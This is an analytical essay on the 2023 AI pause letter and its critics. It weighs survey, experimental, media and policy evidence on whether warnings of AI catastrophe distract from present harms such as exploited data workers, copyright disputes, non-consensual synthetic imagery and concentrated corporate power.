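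Longtermists' priorities depend on the evidence about AI more than the other way round. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that many of them consider AI the leading existential risk of this century, so doubts about that risk could make work on poverty, global health or climate change relatively more attractive. The critics would weaken both the letter and a large part of the longtermist programme if they could show that AI will not threaten humanity, but refuting longtermism would not change the danger to people alive now.

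### What the early signatories said

In spring 2023 Struckman and Kupiec, two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), asked some of the first signatories why they had signed, for *Why They're Worried* (2023). They sent 143 emails, to the first hundred signatories whose addresses were public and to nearly every early signatory at MIT, and received 37 contributions. They interviewed 21 people and offered those without time for an interview a choice of two online forms. The participants came from five continents and included computer scientists, law professors and chief executives.

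Almost none of them had much hope of a six-month pause, and some did not want one. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" of the letter. Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. One anonymous signatory had not read the whole text but signed because they thought AI development was moving too fast and wanted to say so publicly.

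Some wanted to help the companies slow down. Peter Reiner, a professor at the University of British Columbia, thought the letter "gives some cover to companies for being cautious". Others wanted to reach governments or the public. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics in Bristol, said that a thousand signatures would make no difference but regulators would. Vardi valued the letter as the first public statement by many technology leaders that AI was too important to leave to the free market.

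Struckman and Kupiec reported that a large majority of their interviewees did not envisage the letter's "apocalyptic scenario" and that only "a few" shared its focus on existential risk, but they gave no exact number. In a shorter article for Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, they wrote more cautiously that "many" were not primarily concerned about existential risk. Most interviewees mentioned job losses, and several worried about misinformation, concentrated power or people becoming attached to chatbots. Winfield was angry about the treatment of content moderators in Kenya. Apart from the emphasis on job losses and chatbots, much of this resembled the four critics' statement.

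James Koppel, a software researcher, was among those who feared extinction. He argued that nobody should pursue powerful AI if it had even a 1% chance of wiping out humanity. The critics associated this sort of argument with longtermism, but it doesn't require any concern for future generations.

The study has serious limits. Struckman and Kupiec wrote it for a university course, without peer review, and acknowledged a very small sample and "unabashed sampling bias". About three-quarters of the people they contacted did not contribute, and those who did may have been unusually eager to explain where they disagreed with the letter. Most of the interviews took place in late April and early May, after weeks of public criticism, which may have encouraged signatories to distance themselves from the letter's more dramatic passages. Yu-Ting Kuo, a former Microsoft executive whom they quoted on the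 dangers of AI, had not signed the letter.

Struckman and Kupiec reported over 50,000 signatures, while the Future of Life Institute (FLI) now lists 31,810. On either figure, 37 people cannot represent the whole group. The early signatories were also mostly experts whom FLI had approached personally, and they may have had different reasons from the thousands who signed after reading about the letter in the news.

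The students' questionnaires included no questions about extinction or longtermism either. The questions were whether AGI was likely within a lifetime and whether AI would do more good than harm, and a person could answer yes to both without being a longtermist. The signatories are also hard to divide into those worried about the present and those worried about catastrophe. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist in South Africa, feared both fraudsters who cloned people's voices and the use of AI to make a poison that killed large numbers of people.

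Even so, the interviews are good evidence that not everyone who signed was a longtermist. Vardi told the students that people must deal with the "clear and present danger", whether or not doomsday was coming. His support is little evidence of why FLI's staff wrote the letter, but the four critics were wrong if they measured longtermism's influence by the long list of computing professionals who signed.

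## Whether warnings of future catastrophe draw attention from present harms

Gebru and colleagues accused longtermists of ignoring the harm that AI systems were already doing. Other critics made the broader claim, which researchers now call the distraction hypothesis, that talk of existential risk takes attention or resources away from present harms. The letter might have had this effect even though many of its signatories worried about both kinds of harm.

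The hypothesis is really four claims, and any of them could be true without the others.

| Claim | What would settle it |
|---|---|
| The public worries less about present harms after hearing about catastrophe | Experiments that follow people for months and make them choose, for example by dividing a fixed budget between the two |
| Journalists cover present harms less | Monthly counts of stories about each harm, weighted by prominence, before and after events such as the pause letter |
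| Governments do less about present harms | Records of how officials and legislators divided their staff, money and time, and of what they dropped to make room |
| Funders and researchers leave present harms for work on catastrophe | Grant and employment records that show what the money and people were doing before |

The hardest part of every test is working out what would have happened without the warnings. ChatGPT increased interest in all the risks of AI at once, so concern about present harms could have risen after March 2023, but by less than it otherwise would have.

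### The case that warnings distract

Two months after the pause letter, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), of the Oxford Internet Institute, mentioned it in a warning about "sci-fi" "dressed up as science". They wanted people to focus on today's problems instead. The University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today* describes a paper by academic ethicists who thought reporters did the public a disservice by inviting predictions of catastrophe.

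Nature made this argument more fully in a June 2023 editorial that told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". The AI Now Institute, a New York research group whose director is quoted in the editorial, has reproduced the editorial's two main arguments. One is that the idea of an all-powerful machine makes nations compete to build and control it, which brings technology firms investment and weakens the case for regulating them. The other is that doomsday talk lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate and leaves out other communities.

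Neither argument depends on people being able to worry about only one thing at a time. Voters could be equally concerned about biased software and human extinction and still have a government that takes its advice on AI from the companies selling it. The editorial's case is stronger because it is mainly about institutions.

The objection also fits some warnings better than others. The heads of OpenAI and DeepMind signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, which didn't commit them to any action. The pause letter asked their companies to stop work and accept outside audits and legal liability, so it was probably not an attempt to weaken the case for regulation. It may still have encouraged competition between nations, since a government that reads about machines able to outsmart everyone may decide it needs them.

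In an August 2023 essay for Scientific American, *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* (later printed in the magazine as "Theoretical AI Harms Are a Distraction"), Hanna and Bender argued that company laboratories publish pseudoscientific reports that "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios". Their example was a set of voluntary commitments that AI executives made to President Joe Biden that summer. They called these "toothless" and thought the commitments hinted at an apocalypse instead of emphasising real harm.

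This is a plausible account of what a company might want, since a voluntary promise about a remote danger restricts it much less than a binding rule about a product already on sale. But companies can also argue that talk of future catastrophe is a distraction. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025) notes that Nick Clegg, then president of global affairs at Meta, said current problems deserved full attention and was sceptical of futuristic predictions. A firm that wants no limits on its next model has good reason to say this. Because companies can benefit from emphasising either present or future harms, their interests can't establish which emphasis is the distraction.

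### The replies

The Future of Life Institute answered that present harms and the dangers of advanced AI "are not mutually exclusive challenges". It pointed out that it had supported the European Union's AI Act and arms control for autonomous weapons. This shows that one organisation can care about both, which few critics would deny. Their complaint was about limited time and money, and compatible aims can still compete for these, for example when a parliamentary committee decides what to discuss.

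A better reply is that some measures serve both aims. In the TIME article *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, the doctoral researchers Brauner and Chan argued that dealing with current problems could help prevent extinction. A Noema essay that was sceptical about extinction warned that such talk would distract regulators, but it also argued that work on present concerns could reduce long-term risks. An auditor with access to a company's models, for instance, could test them for both bias and dangerous abilities.

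Measures against present harms only partly overlap with measures against existential threats. Swoboda and colleagues concede that removing biased and toxic material from training data might be a priority for someone worried about present harms but useless against an existential threat.

The philosopher Huw Price, who co-founded Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, replied directly to Nature's editorial. He and Matthew Connelly circulated a first version, *Nature and the Machines* (Price and Connelly, 2023), within weeks of the editorial. In the published article, *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024), he argued that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it.

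Price's main example was the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. Engineers had warned the night before that cold weather could make the rubber seals in its booster rockets fail, and managers overruled them. NASA's management put the risk of losing a shuttle at one in 100,000 launches, while engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman consulted put it nearer one in 100. Price suggested that the risk from a technology that might kill everyone should be no higher than the risk of a serious accident on a commercial flight, about one in 10 million. Anyone dismissing the danger must therefore be extremely confident, and he thought Nature's editors could not have had the expertise to justify such confidence.

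Price's argument is effective against the editorial's dismissive tone, including its description of the warnings as "fearmongering". It is weaker against the distraction hypothesis, because a real danger can still distract people from another one. A hospital should examine everyone with chest pains, though most turn out to be fine, but each examination takes a doctor away from patients who are certainly ill. Price accepted that time and money are limited and that people must choose how to use them. He thought this was a reason for researchers on both kinds of risk to work together, and he called the quarrel between them itself an "unnecessary distraction".

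Swoboda and colleagues tried to test the hypothesis by setting it out as a formal argument:

1. Talk of existential risk has four effects:
   - it increases hype and investment in AI
   - it lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation
   - it lets companies turn public discussion towards future risks
   - it leads politicians to focus legislation on future AI.
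2. If it has these effects, it distracts from present harms.
3. Therefore it distracts from present harms.

Swoboda and colleagues found little evidence for the first premise. Investment in generative AI, which produces text and images, rose almost eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT could explain both the investment and the fear. Executives have also dominated policy debates in the tobacco and energy industries, where they usually played risks down. Against the claim that companies prefer to discuss the future, the researchers pointed to Google, whose chief executive called its historically inaccurate AI images "unacceptable" in 2024, and which took the image generator offline.

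The paper is convincing about investment but less so about the companies. A company can apologise for embarrassing pictures and still prefer to talk to ministers about the distant future. The paper's version of the argument is also harder to defend than necessary, because its first premise lists four effects when one could be enough to cause some distraction. The paper concludes that the hypothesis is "largely unsupported", which is fair, but missing evidence does not show that the hypothesis is false. Risto Uuk, one of the paper's authors, works for the Future of Life Institute.

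### What the public worries about

The best evidence concerns the public. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), University of Zurich political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi reported three online experiments with 10,800 people. They registered their hypotheses before collecting the data, which makes it harder to pick out convenient results afterwards. The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

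Hoes and Gilardi divided the participants in each experiment into four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity, another about its immediate harms and the third about its benefits. The fourth group read nothing. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in wording or political slant would not affect the results.

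Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In the first experiment they rated AI's capability to cause each outcome. Hoes and Gilardi came to suspect that this question mixed up how likely an outcome was with how serious it would be, so in the second they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be. The third experiment used all three measures.

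The table gives the change in the average rating among people who read the existential headlines. An asterisk marks a result that remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for the number of hypotheses they tested.

| Rating | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* | not asked | +0.25* |
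| Capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18* | not asked | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about catastrophe and, if anything, more inclined to think AI capable of immediate harm as well. Only the fall of 0.42 points in the second experiment supports the distraction hypothesis, and after the adjustment it narrowly missed the usual 0.05 threshold for significance (p = 0.051). The larger third experiment did not reproduce the fall. Its figures imply a margin of error of roughly 0.3 points either way, so they are hard to reconcile with a true fall of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale.

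In the third experiment, people in every group also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and that immediate harm was more likely. They rated the impact of the two about equally. If warnings of extinction had been crowding out all other concerns since early 2023, Americans questioned more than a year later would probably have answered differently.

Participants in these experiments read five headlines once and answered straight away, whereas the critics were worried about months of coverage. The group that read nothing had also lived through a year of public argument about extinction, so Hoes and Gilardi measured the effect of slightly more exposure to it. Ratings are also a poor way to detect a change in priorities, because a person can give every danger nine out of ten. Participants in the first two experiments also ranked the risks, but the effects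 reported in the article come from the ratings.

The paper's title is an unqualified claim that these narratives "do not distract". The data support the more careful statement Hoes made in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of alertness to present ones.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 short messages about AI on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time. Jobs came first and children also did well, while existential risk came last. According to the paper's summary, existential risk was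 the weakest theme in every demographic group, but in the detailed results it ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

This suggests that extinction attracts less public attention than other AI risks, although it doesn't test distraction directly, since nobody measured whether reading about extinction changed a person's view of job losses. Trippenbach and colleagues work for campaign and policy groups that want action on AI risks, including catastrophic ones, yet they concluded that campaigners should talk about jobs and children instead. They also noted that Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed close to zero through the pause letter and the extinction statement, and rose only in August 2025, when newspapers reported on suicides linked to chatbots.

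### What journalists cover

Existential risk takes up a small part of the news about AI. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) found 16,312 English-language articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024, that reported some risk or harm from AI. Existential risks appeared in 7.2% of them. About half mentioned risks the paper classed as societal, such as job losses and political deception, and a third mentioned legal risks, mostly discrimination and breaches of privacy.

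That figure is approximate. The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o to sort the articles' contents into categories, and it put 14.6% of 1,060 human-labelled test examples into a plainly wrong category. They also had to leave out most of the articles they found, often because of paywalls. But even if the true share were twice as high, existential risk would still be a minority interest.

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), by the same researchers, covers six countries and uses a different set of categories. A fifth of the American articles dealt with the safety, failures and limitations of AI systems. This category also includes ordinary faults, so the figure is not a count of stories about extinction. Within it, left-leaning outlets wrote about chatbots with weak safeguards, while right-leaning outlets concentrated on machines that might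 wipe out humanity.

Extinction warnings could have dominated the news for a few weeks and still made up a small share of coverage over almost three years. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* cites a study of British headlines from early 2023, which found that they were often sensational and tended towards warnings. Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* acknowledges that some journalists prioritise extinction, but reports that several studies found that the industry led coverage of AI and critical voices did not dominate it. If that is right, industry press releases may have taken more space from present harms than the pause letter did.

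The most useful evidence would track news coverage over time, and a little exists from Sweden. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) found a sharp increase in articles about AI from January 2023. Most articles made no central argument about risk, but those about short-term risks, such as racial bias in police facial recognition, increased more than those about long-term risks. This is the opposite of what would be expected if warnings of catastrophe drew attention from present harms. However, the study covers only one country and cannot show how many articles about bias Swedish editors would have printed without the warnings of extinction.

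Environmental damage is the present harm that has most plausibly been neglected. The stochastic parrots paper discussed it before any other harm, but only 1.9% of the articles in the 27-country study mentioned it, about a quarter as many as mentioned existential risk. The study does not show that coverage of existential risk displaced coverage of environmental damage. Environmental damage would still be the best place to start looking for displacement, because totals for "present harms" can hide a decline in coverage of a particular one.

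### What governments do

Opinion surveys are a poor guide to what governments do about AI. Trippenbach and colleagues found that people consider AI a less important problem than war, climate change or unemployment, and they cite research showing that when the public ranks an issue low, elites and institutions largely determine policy. A few advisers could therefore change a government's priorities even if public opinion stayed the same. The Zurich experiments included only members of the public, so they could not have detected such a change or a shift in funding.

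Events in the first eighteen months after the pause letter mostly count against the hypothesis that warnings of future catastrophe draw attention from present harms. Biden's executive order on AI, issued seven months after the letter, covered bias, disinformation, fraud and job losses. In 2024 California's legislature evidently found time for both subjects in one session, passing several bills against deepfakes and one against catastrophic risks from the largest models. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the deepfake bills and vetoed the other, partly because he thought it overlooked dangers from smaller models.

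The British government's AI Safety Summit of November 2023 is better evidence for the critics. It concentrated on catastrophic risks, and only one of its four round tables on risk dealt with democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers said that existing international bodies and national governments were better placed to handle those issues. Swoboda and colleagues defend this division by comparing it to climate summits, which give global warming priority over local air pollution. The comparison fits a biased welfare system in one country, but it fits misinformation and the labour behind chatbots less well, because both cross borders.

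Narayanan had complained in 2023 that science-fiction worries were diverting resources from real security problems. After the Zurich paper appeared, he wrote on social media that he had been wrong about the distraction argument and had changed his mind more than a year before. He distinguished between distraction of individuals and distraction of the coalitions that influence policy, and thought that neither had happened. He also thought the AI safety and AI ethics camps had benefited from each other since Biden's order, though they were generally unwilling to work together.

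Events in 2025 support him. President Donald Trump rescinded Biden's order, and with it the measures on bias. According to Brookings, policymakers at that year's summit in Paris moved away from existential risk. Official interest in both present harms and future catastrophe thus rose in 2023 and fell in 2025. If warnings of catastrophe had been holding back action on present harms, such action should have become easier as the warnings lost influence. The most likely explanation is that attention to both depends on whether a government wants to regulate AI at all.

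When the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, it said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech and would study serious risks such as the use of AI in cyberattacks and in making chemical and biological weapons. The institute thus set aside a present harm, bias, in favour of possible catastrophes. But its new remit also included fraud and child sexual abuse, which are present harms too, and the new name reflected a turn towards national security more than a fear of machines escaping control. Blaming the pause letter would require internal papers showing that officials had planned work on bias and dropped it because of warnings like FLI's.

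American federal documents on AI do contain little about some of the critics' subjects. In *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) examined 684 laws, proposals, orders and other documents on AI from January 2020 to January 2026. They used an AI model to classify the documents and found that security, robustness and governance failures received more attention than most social, economic and environmental risks. Environmental harm and the devaluing of human work were rarely covered, and seldom in any detail.

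Critics could take this as a sign that technical worries have displaced social ones. However, the documents also had little coverage of the risks that arise when many AI systems interact, a fairly speculative worry, while robustness and security matter for the chatbots people already use. The pattern looks more like a preference for engineering problems than for future ones. Hung and colleagues also caution that general laws, which they did not study, may cover the neglected risks. Employment law, for example, protects workers whether or not it mentions AI. Their collection includes three years of documents from before the pause letter and almost three from after it, so comparing the two periods would be an easy first test of whether social risks received less coverage after the letter.

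### Where money and people go

The evidence about funding consists mostly of scattered grants. Swoboda and colleagues cite continued support for AI ethics organisations as a sign that these organisations have not suffered. In 2023 the Ford and MacArthur foundations, both major funders of the field, made large grants to groups including DAIR and the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software. On 1 November, the day the British summit opened, ten American foundations said they would give more than $200 million for work on present harms, but did not say over what period.

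These grants make a sudden collapse in funding very unlikely. They don't rule out a slower decline, because foundations often plan their spending a year or more ahead. Donors may also have given more because the argument about extinction had made AI a fashionable cause, in which case the warnings helped the critics raise money.

Whether work on catastrophe takes money from work on present harms depends largely on what its donors would otherwise have funded. Open Philanthropy came to AI through effective altruism, and without its concern about AI risk it would more probably have spent the money on malaria or pandemics than on DAIR. Donors like that are more likely to be diverting money from global health than from AI ethics. But when a government research council has a single budget for the risks of AI, every grant for one kind of work leaves less for the other. The councils' award records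 would therefore be a better place to look for distraction than the accounts of private foundations.

There is even less evidence on whether the warnings draw researchers away from present harms. A doctoral student who studies loss of control cannot spend those years on biased lending, but might otherwise have gone into finance. Surveys of AI safety researchers could cover what they would have worked on otherwise. Ethics teams inside companies can also lose staff for reasons unrelated to existential risk. Google, for example, parted with Gebru and Mitchell two years before the pause letter.

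Some effort has moved toward present harms. In March 2026 Florida's governor told state agencies to work with the Future of Life Institute on training for crisis counsellors and on a form for reporting harm from AI companion apps. Voters in the message test responded to dangers to children, which may be one reason an organisation known for warning about catastrophe would take up such work. The work is good for children, but it doesn't help everyone the four critics had in mind. Inequality did poorly in the same test, and a campaign about American jobs and families would do little for a content moderator in Kenya.

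## Workers, data and corporate power: the harms named and the remedies proposed

FLI and its four critics both wanted new rules for AI companies, and governments have since adopted some of what each proposed. How useful those rules are depends on how serious the harms are, and there is now much more evidence about those harms than there was in March 2023.

### Data workers

The critics already had good evidence of exploited labour. Two months before the letter, Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, described how OpenAI made ChatGPT less likely to produce abusive text. To train a program to recognise hate speech, violence and sexual abuse, the company needed examples that people had read and labelled. It sent tens of thousands of passages to Sama, a San Francisco firm with an office in Nairobi, where about three dozen people read and labelled them.

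OpenAI agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour, and the workers took home between $1.32 and $2. The most junior could reach $1.44 after tax if they exceeded all their targets, when the minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52. Sama disputed some of this, saying that take-home pay was $1.46 to $3.74 an hour and that the $12.50 also covered buildings, benefits and supervisors. Perrigo's evidence on wages is strong because he had seen payslips and internal documents. His evidence on psychological harm comes from only four workers, all of whom said the job had scarred them.

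Sama ended the contracts eight months early, after OpenAI asked it to collect sexual and violent images, some illegal. Most of the workers moved to lower-paid projects and others lost their jobs. One worker recalled telling managers that "for us, it was a way to provide for our families". The workers needed better conditions, and a client or contractor does not provide those by ending a contract.

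Pay in Kenya does not seem to have improved much since. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) includes a December 2025 survey of 134 Kenyan data workers. Their most common pay was $200 to $300 a month, against a national average of $540, and about half worked 40 to 60 hours a week. Someone who earned $250 a month for 50-hour weeks would make about $1.15 an hour. Sixty saw graphic material every day, and the survey found no sign that they earned more for it. Fifty-one said they had worked directly for OpenAI, though some probably meant that a contractor had assigned them to OpenAI projects.

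Companies often answer such findings by pointing to the legal minimum. Scale AI, a large American supplier of data work, told AFP (2025) that it paid at least the minimum wage wherever it operated and offered workers mental health support. WageIndicator's *Life After Meta* (2026), a survey of 57 Kenyan data workers, suggests that workers can earn the minimum wage and still not have enough to live on. In the survey, 94% of the women and 72% of the men earned at least the minimum for similar jobs, but only two in ten men and none of the women earned enough to live on after paying for their own internet, electricity and insurance. Many also feared losing the work, because Meta had just ended its contract with Sama and more than 1,000 people had lost their jobs.

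Low monthly pay can also come from too few hours. Raymond (2026) surveyed Egyptian data workers and found average platform earnings of about $59 a month, well under the minimum wage of $147. But the workers averaged only 12.3 hours a week on the platforms, so they earned about $1.10 an hour, more than a full-time worker on the minimum wage would get. Three in four still depended on this income to pay their bills. Steady work, or pay for the time they spend looking for work, would help them more than a higher hourly rate. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* cites a 2022 study in which about a third of the time people spent on such platforms was unpaid.

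Some of these problems are just as common in rich countries. The union AWU-CWA and the campaign group TechEquity surveyed 160 American data workers in 2025 for *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*. The median wage was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, and a quarter relied on public assistance. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, but only 30% said they were paid for that time. A few specialists earn far more. An article from ADM+S, an Australian research centre, puts pay for rare tasks that require a doctorate at 400 to 800 Australian dollars an hour, while most of the workers its author interviewed normally received as little as six dollars a day.

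Worker organisations helped recruit participants for the two Kenyan surveys and the American one, and people with grievances may have been more likely to answer, so the results cannot show how common bad conditions are across the industry. But they are consistent with one another and with Sama's payslips, which makes it hard to dismiss the 2023 case as isolated.

Koebler (2026) interviewed Michael Geoffrey Asia for *'AI Is African Intelligence'*. Asia spent eight hours a day labelling pornography, then worked a second job writing the messages of supposed AI sex chatbots. He developed insomnia and post-traumatic stress disorder. He is now an officer of Kenya's Data Labelers Association, which campaigns for better pay, mental health care and an end to strict secrecy agreements.

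The letter's drafters did not mention any of these people. They asked whether to "automate away all the jobs", which concerns workers AI might replace, while the critics wrote about workers AI depends on. The two groups overlap more than either side noticed. In the American survey, 52% of data workers believed they were training AI to replace other people's jobs, and 36% believed they were training it to replace their own.

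### Writers' and artists' work

The letter also left out what the critics called "massive data theft". By March 2023 it was clear that companies had trained models on text and pictures from the internet without asking the people who made them, but nobody had established that this was illegal. OpenAI refused to describe GPT-4's training data, which made it harder for writers and artists to find out whether the company had used their work.

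American courts have since had to decide whether such copying is "fair use", which the law allows without permission. Judges consider, among other things, the copy's purpose and whether it damages the market for the original. Two federal district judges ruled in June 2025, and EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* (2026) stresses that each decision depended on the facts of its case. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the judge held that training a model on books was fair use but keeping a library of pirated copies was not. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, the authors lost largely because they had not shown that Meta's models harmed the market for their books.

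Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the *Bartz* case. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* that the court approved the settlement in July 2026. The payment was for pirating books. Under the judge's reasoning, a company that bought one copy of each book and trained on those copies would owe the authors nothing more.

The first appeals court to consider AI training ruled the other way on 29 September 2026. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* explains that Ross Intelligence, a start-up, had used material derived from Thomson Reuters' summaries of legal points to build a search tool for lawyers. The court rejected Ross's fair use defence. Mills reads the decision as ruling out fair use wherever a market for licences exists or is emerging, and Madigan (2026) gives a similar warning in *Fair Use Analysis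 in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. Madigan's employer, the Copyright Alliance, represents copyright owners and has filed a brief against OpenAI in New York. The judges were more cautious, and Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that they stressed this was not a generative AI case.

*Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026) concluded in November that American courts had not settled whether training on copyrighted work is lawful, so "theft" is still an accusation rather than a legal finding about training in general. An illustrator can still reasonably object on moral grounds to competing with a machine trained on her pictures, whether or not the copying was legal.

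But stronger copyright could worsen another harm the critics named, the concentration of power. Thomson Reuters is a large company, and Ross, which it defeated, has gone out of business. If every developer needs licences for its training data, Google can afford them more easily than a university or a new firm can. The critics' statement avoids this problem because it asks companies to disclose their data but doesn't say they should have to license it.

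### Synthetic media

The letter came closest to its critics' views when it addressed synthetic media. Its drafters asked about propaganda and proposed watermarks to identify machine-made material. They did not mention the critics' other concern, that such material repeats prejudice.

The evidence in March 2023 was mostly about what might happen. The fake picture of the Pope had fooled people without hurting anyone, and Narayanan and Kapoor had seen no prominent propaganda campaign that used language models. CNET's faulty financial articles were better evidence of damage, though they came from carelessness rather than intent to deceive.

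The evidence of harm to women is now much stronger. Grok, a chatbot made by Musk's company xAI, is available on his social network, X. Human Rights Watch's *The Human Cost of Unregulated AI Tools* (2026) reports that Grok generated about 4.4 million images on X in nine days and that nearly half contained sexualised imagery of women. Some showed real people, whom users had asked Grok to "undress" without their consent. xAI's terms banned violations of privacy, but Human Rights Watch found no apparent safeguards to enforce the ban.

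This is the kind of harm the four critics had in mind when they wrote that synthetic media "reproduces systems of oppression". It is weaker support for their claim about the "information ecosystem", because many people who saw these pictures knew they were fake. For the same reason, it shows the limits of watermarking, which both sides proposed. Viewers can learn from a watermark that a picture of a naked woman is synthetic, but the woman in it is still humiliated. She needs the company to block such requests, and someone she can sue if it doesn't.

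This episode makes Musk's signature on a letter warning about machine-generated falsehoods look worse, but it doesn't discredit the letter's proposals. The drafters had called for regulators and legal liability, and a regulator with power over xAI might have stopped Grok sooner.

### Concentrated power

In April 2023 the AI Now Institute argued that large AI models strengthen a few companies, because only the richest firms can afford the computing power and data needed to build them. Researchers had estimated that the computing to train PaLM, one of Google's models, cost about $20 million and that running ChatGPT cost $3 million a month. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Microsoft's partner OpenAI had developed nearly all the largest models. The institute expected them to keep their lead even if costs fell, because they had the experience and the staff.

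It also described how the industry used its influence. In September 2022, ten trade associations, led by the Software Alliance, had opposed making developers of general-purpose AI legally liable under the planned European law. They argued that liability would hurt small open-source programmers, although the largest models came from the largest companies.

The prediction has turned out half right. Anthropic, a newcomer founded in 2021, now makes one of the two models that lead Epoch AI's benchmark index, and OpenAI makes the other. But both companies have relied on older tech giants for money and computers, OpenAI on Microsoft and Anthropic on Amazon and Google. The data centres required have also become enormous. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* describes a Microsoft data centre project in Wisconsin that will cost $106 billion and use as much electricity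 as 3.3 million of the state's households. A data centre serves many models for many years, so its price is not comparable with the cost of training PaLM, but few companies in any industry could afford it.

Workers further down the supply chain have little power because the work is so scattered. The 160 Americans in the union survey worked for 28 suppliers, and one supplier, GlobalLogic, used at least seven subcontractors to staff projects for Google. Google decides how much money enters the chain but is not the employer, so a worker who wants a raise has to ask a subcontractor that is competing on price with at least six others.

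The drafters of the pause letter touched on this subject when they wrote that "unelected tech leaders" should not make decisions for everyone. They were more concerned with who decides whether to build dangerous machines than with wages or markets. The Future of Life Institute has since moved closer to the critics. In March 2026 it announced a "Pro-Human AI Declaration" and warned that companies were racing to replace people in more and more roles, "concentrating power in unaccountable institutions".

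### The two sets of remedies

The letter's governance proposals and the critics' demands overlap a good deal:

| Subject | The pause letter | The counter-statement |
|---|---|---|
| Larger models | Stop training them for at least six months; governments to impose a moratorium if necessary | No request for a pause; regulation should shape what companies choose to build |
| Oversight | New AI regulators, outside audits, and tracking of powerful systems and large computing facilities | Regulation that protects people's rights and interests; no particular body |
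| Disclosure | More transparent systems, but no duty to publish training data | A duty to document and disclose training data and model designs |
| Synthetic media | Provenance and watermarking systems, which would also help to trace leaked models | People should always be able to tell when they encounter it |
| Liability | Liability for "AI-caused harm", without naming who is liable | Builders are accountable for what their products produce |
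| Research | Public money for technical AI safety research | No funding proposal |
| Labour | Institutions to cope with economic disruption | An end to exploitative practices, and a say for gig workers and people who filter toxic material |

The measures in the two columns are compatible. The drafters and the critics agreed on labelling and on holding someone liable, and the documents in the second column would make the auditing in the first easier.

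In their proposed remedies, the letter's drafters and its critics differ most clearly over disclosure. The drafters would have given independent experts access to information inside the companies, whereas the critics wanted the public to have access too. Publication helps artists find out whether a company used their work and lets any researcher look for bias, but it also makes a powerful model easier to copy. People who fear such models will therefore prefer confidential audits to publication, and the preference will be reversed among those who distrust the companies and the experts they choose.

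The letter's drafters and its critics disagree less about liability than their wording suggests, because the drafters never proposed holding the machine itself liable. It is harder to decide how to divide responsibility among several people and firms. When a Grok user makes a sexual picture of a classmate, the user typed the request, xAI built the generator and X displayed the result. The critics' rule would hold xAI responsible, which is sensible when a company could easily have blocked the request. Section 230, a provision of American law, has long protected websites from liability for what their users post. But Stanford HAI's *Who Is Liable When Generative AI Says Something Harmful* notes that Supreme Court Justice Neil Gorsuch has suggested this protection probably does not extend to generative AI.

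Neither rule would help data workers. The critics would hold builders responsible for a product's outputs, but an underpaid labeller in Nairobi is harmed by its production. The critics called for an end to exploitative labour practices but did not say how a government should achieve this. One way would be to make the client at the top of the chain responsible for workers' pay and medical care at every contractor below it. Under such a rule, OpenAI could not have responded that Sama was responsible for both.

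The drafters wanted public money for technical safety research, while Bender preferred to fund fields that study how AI affects people. A government could fund both, since both cost little by the industry's standards. It is less clear who should choose the projects, because the critics are suspicious of academics with ties to Silicon Valley.

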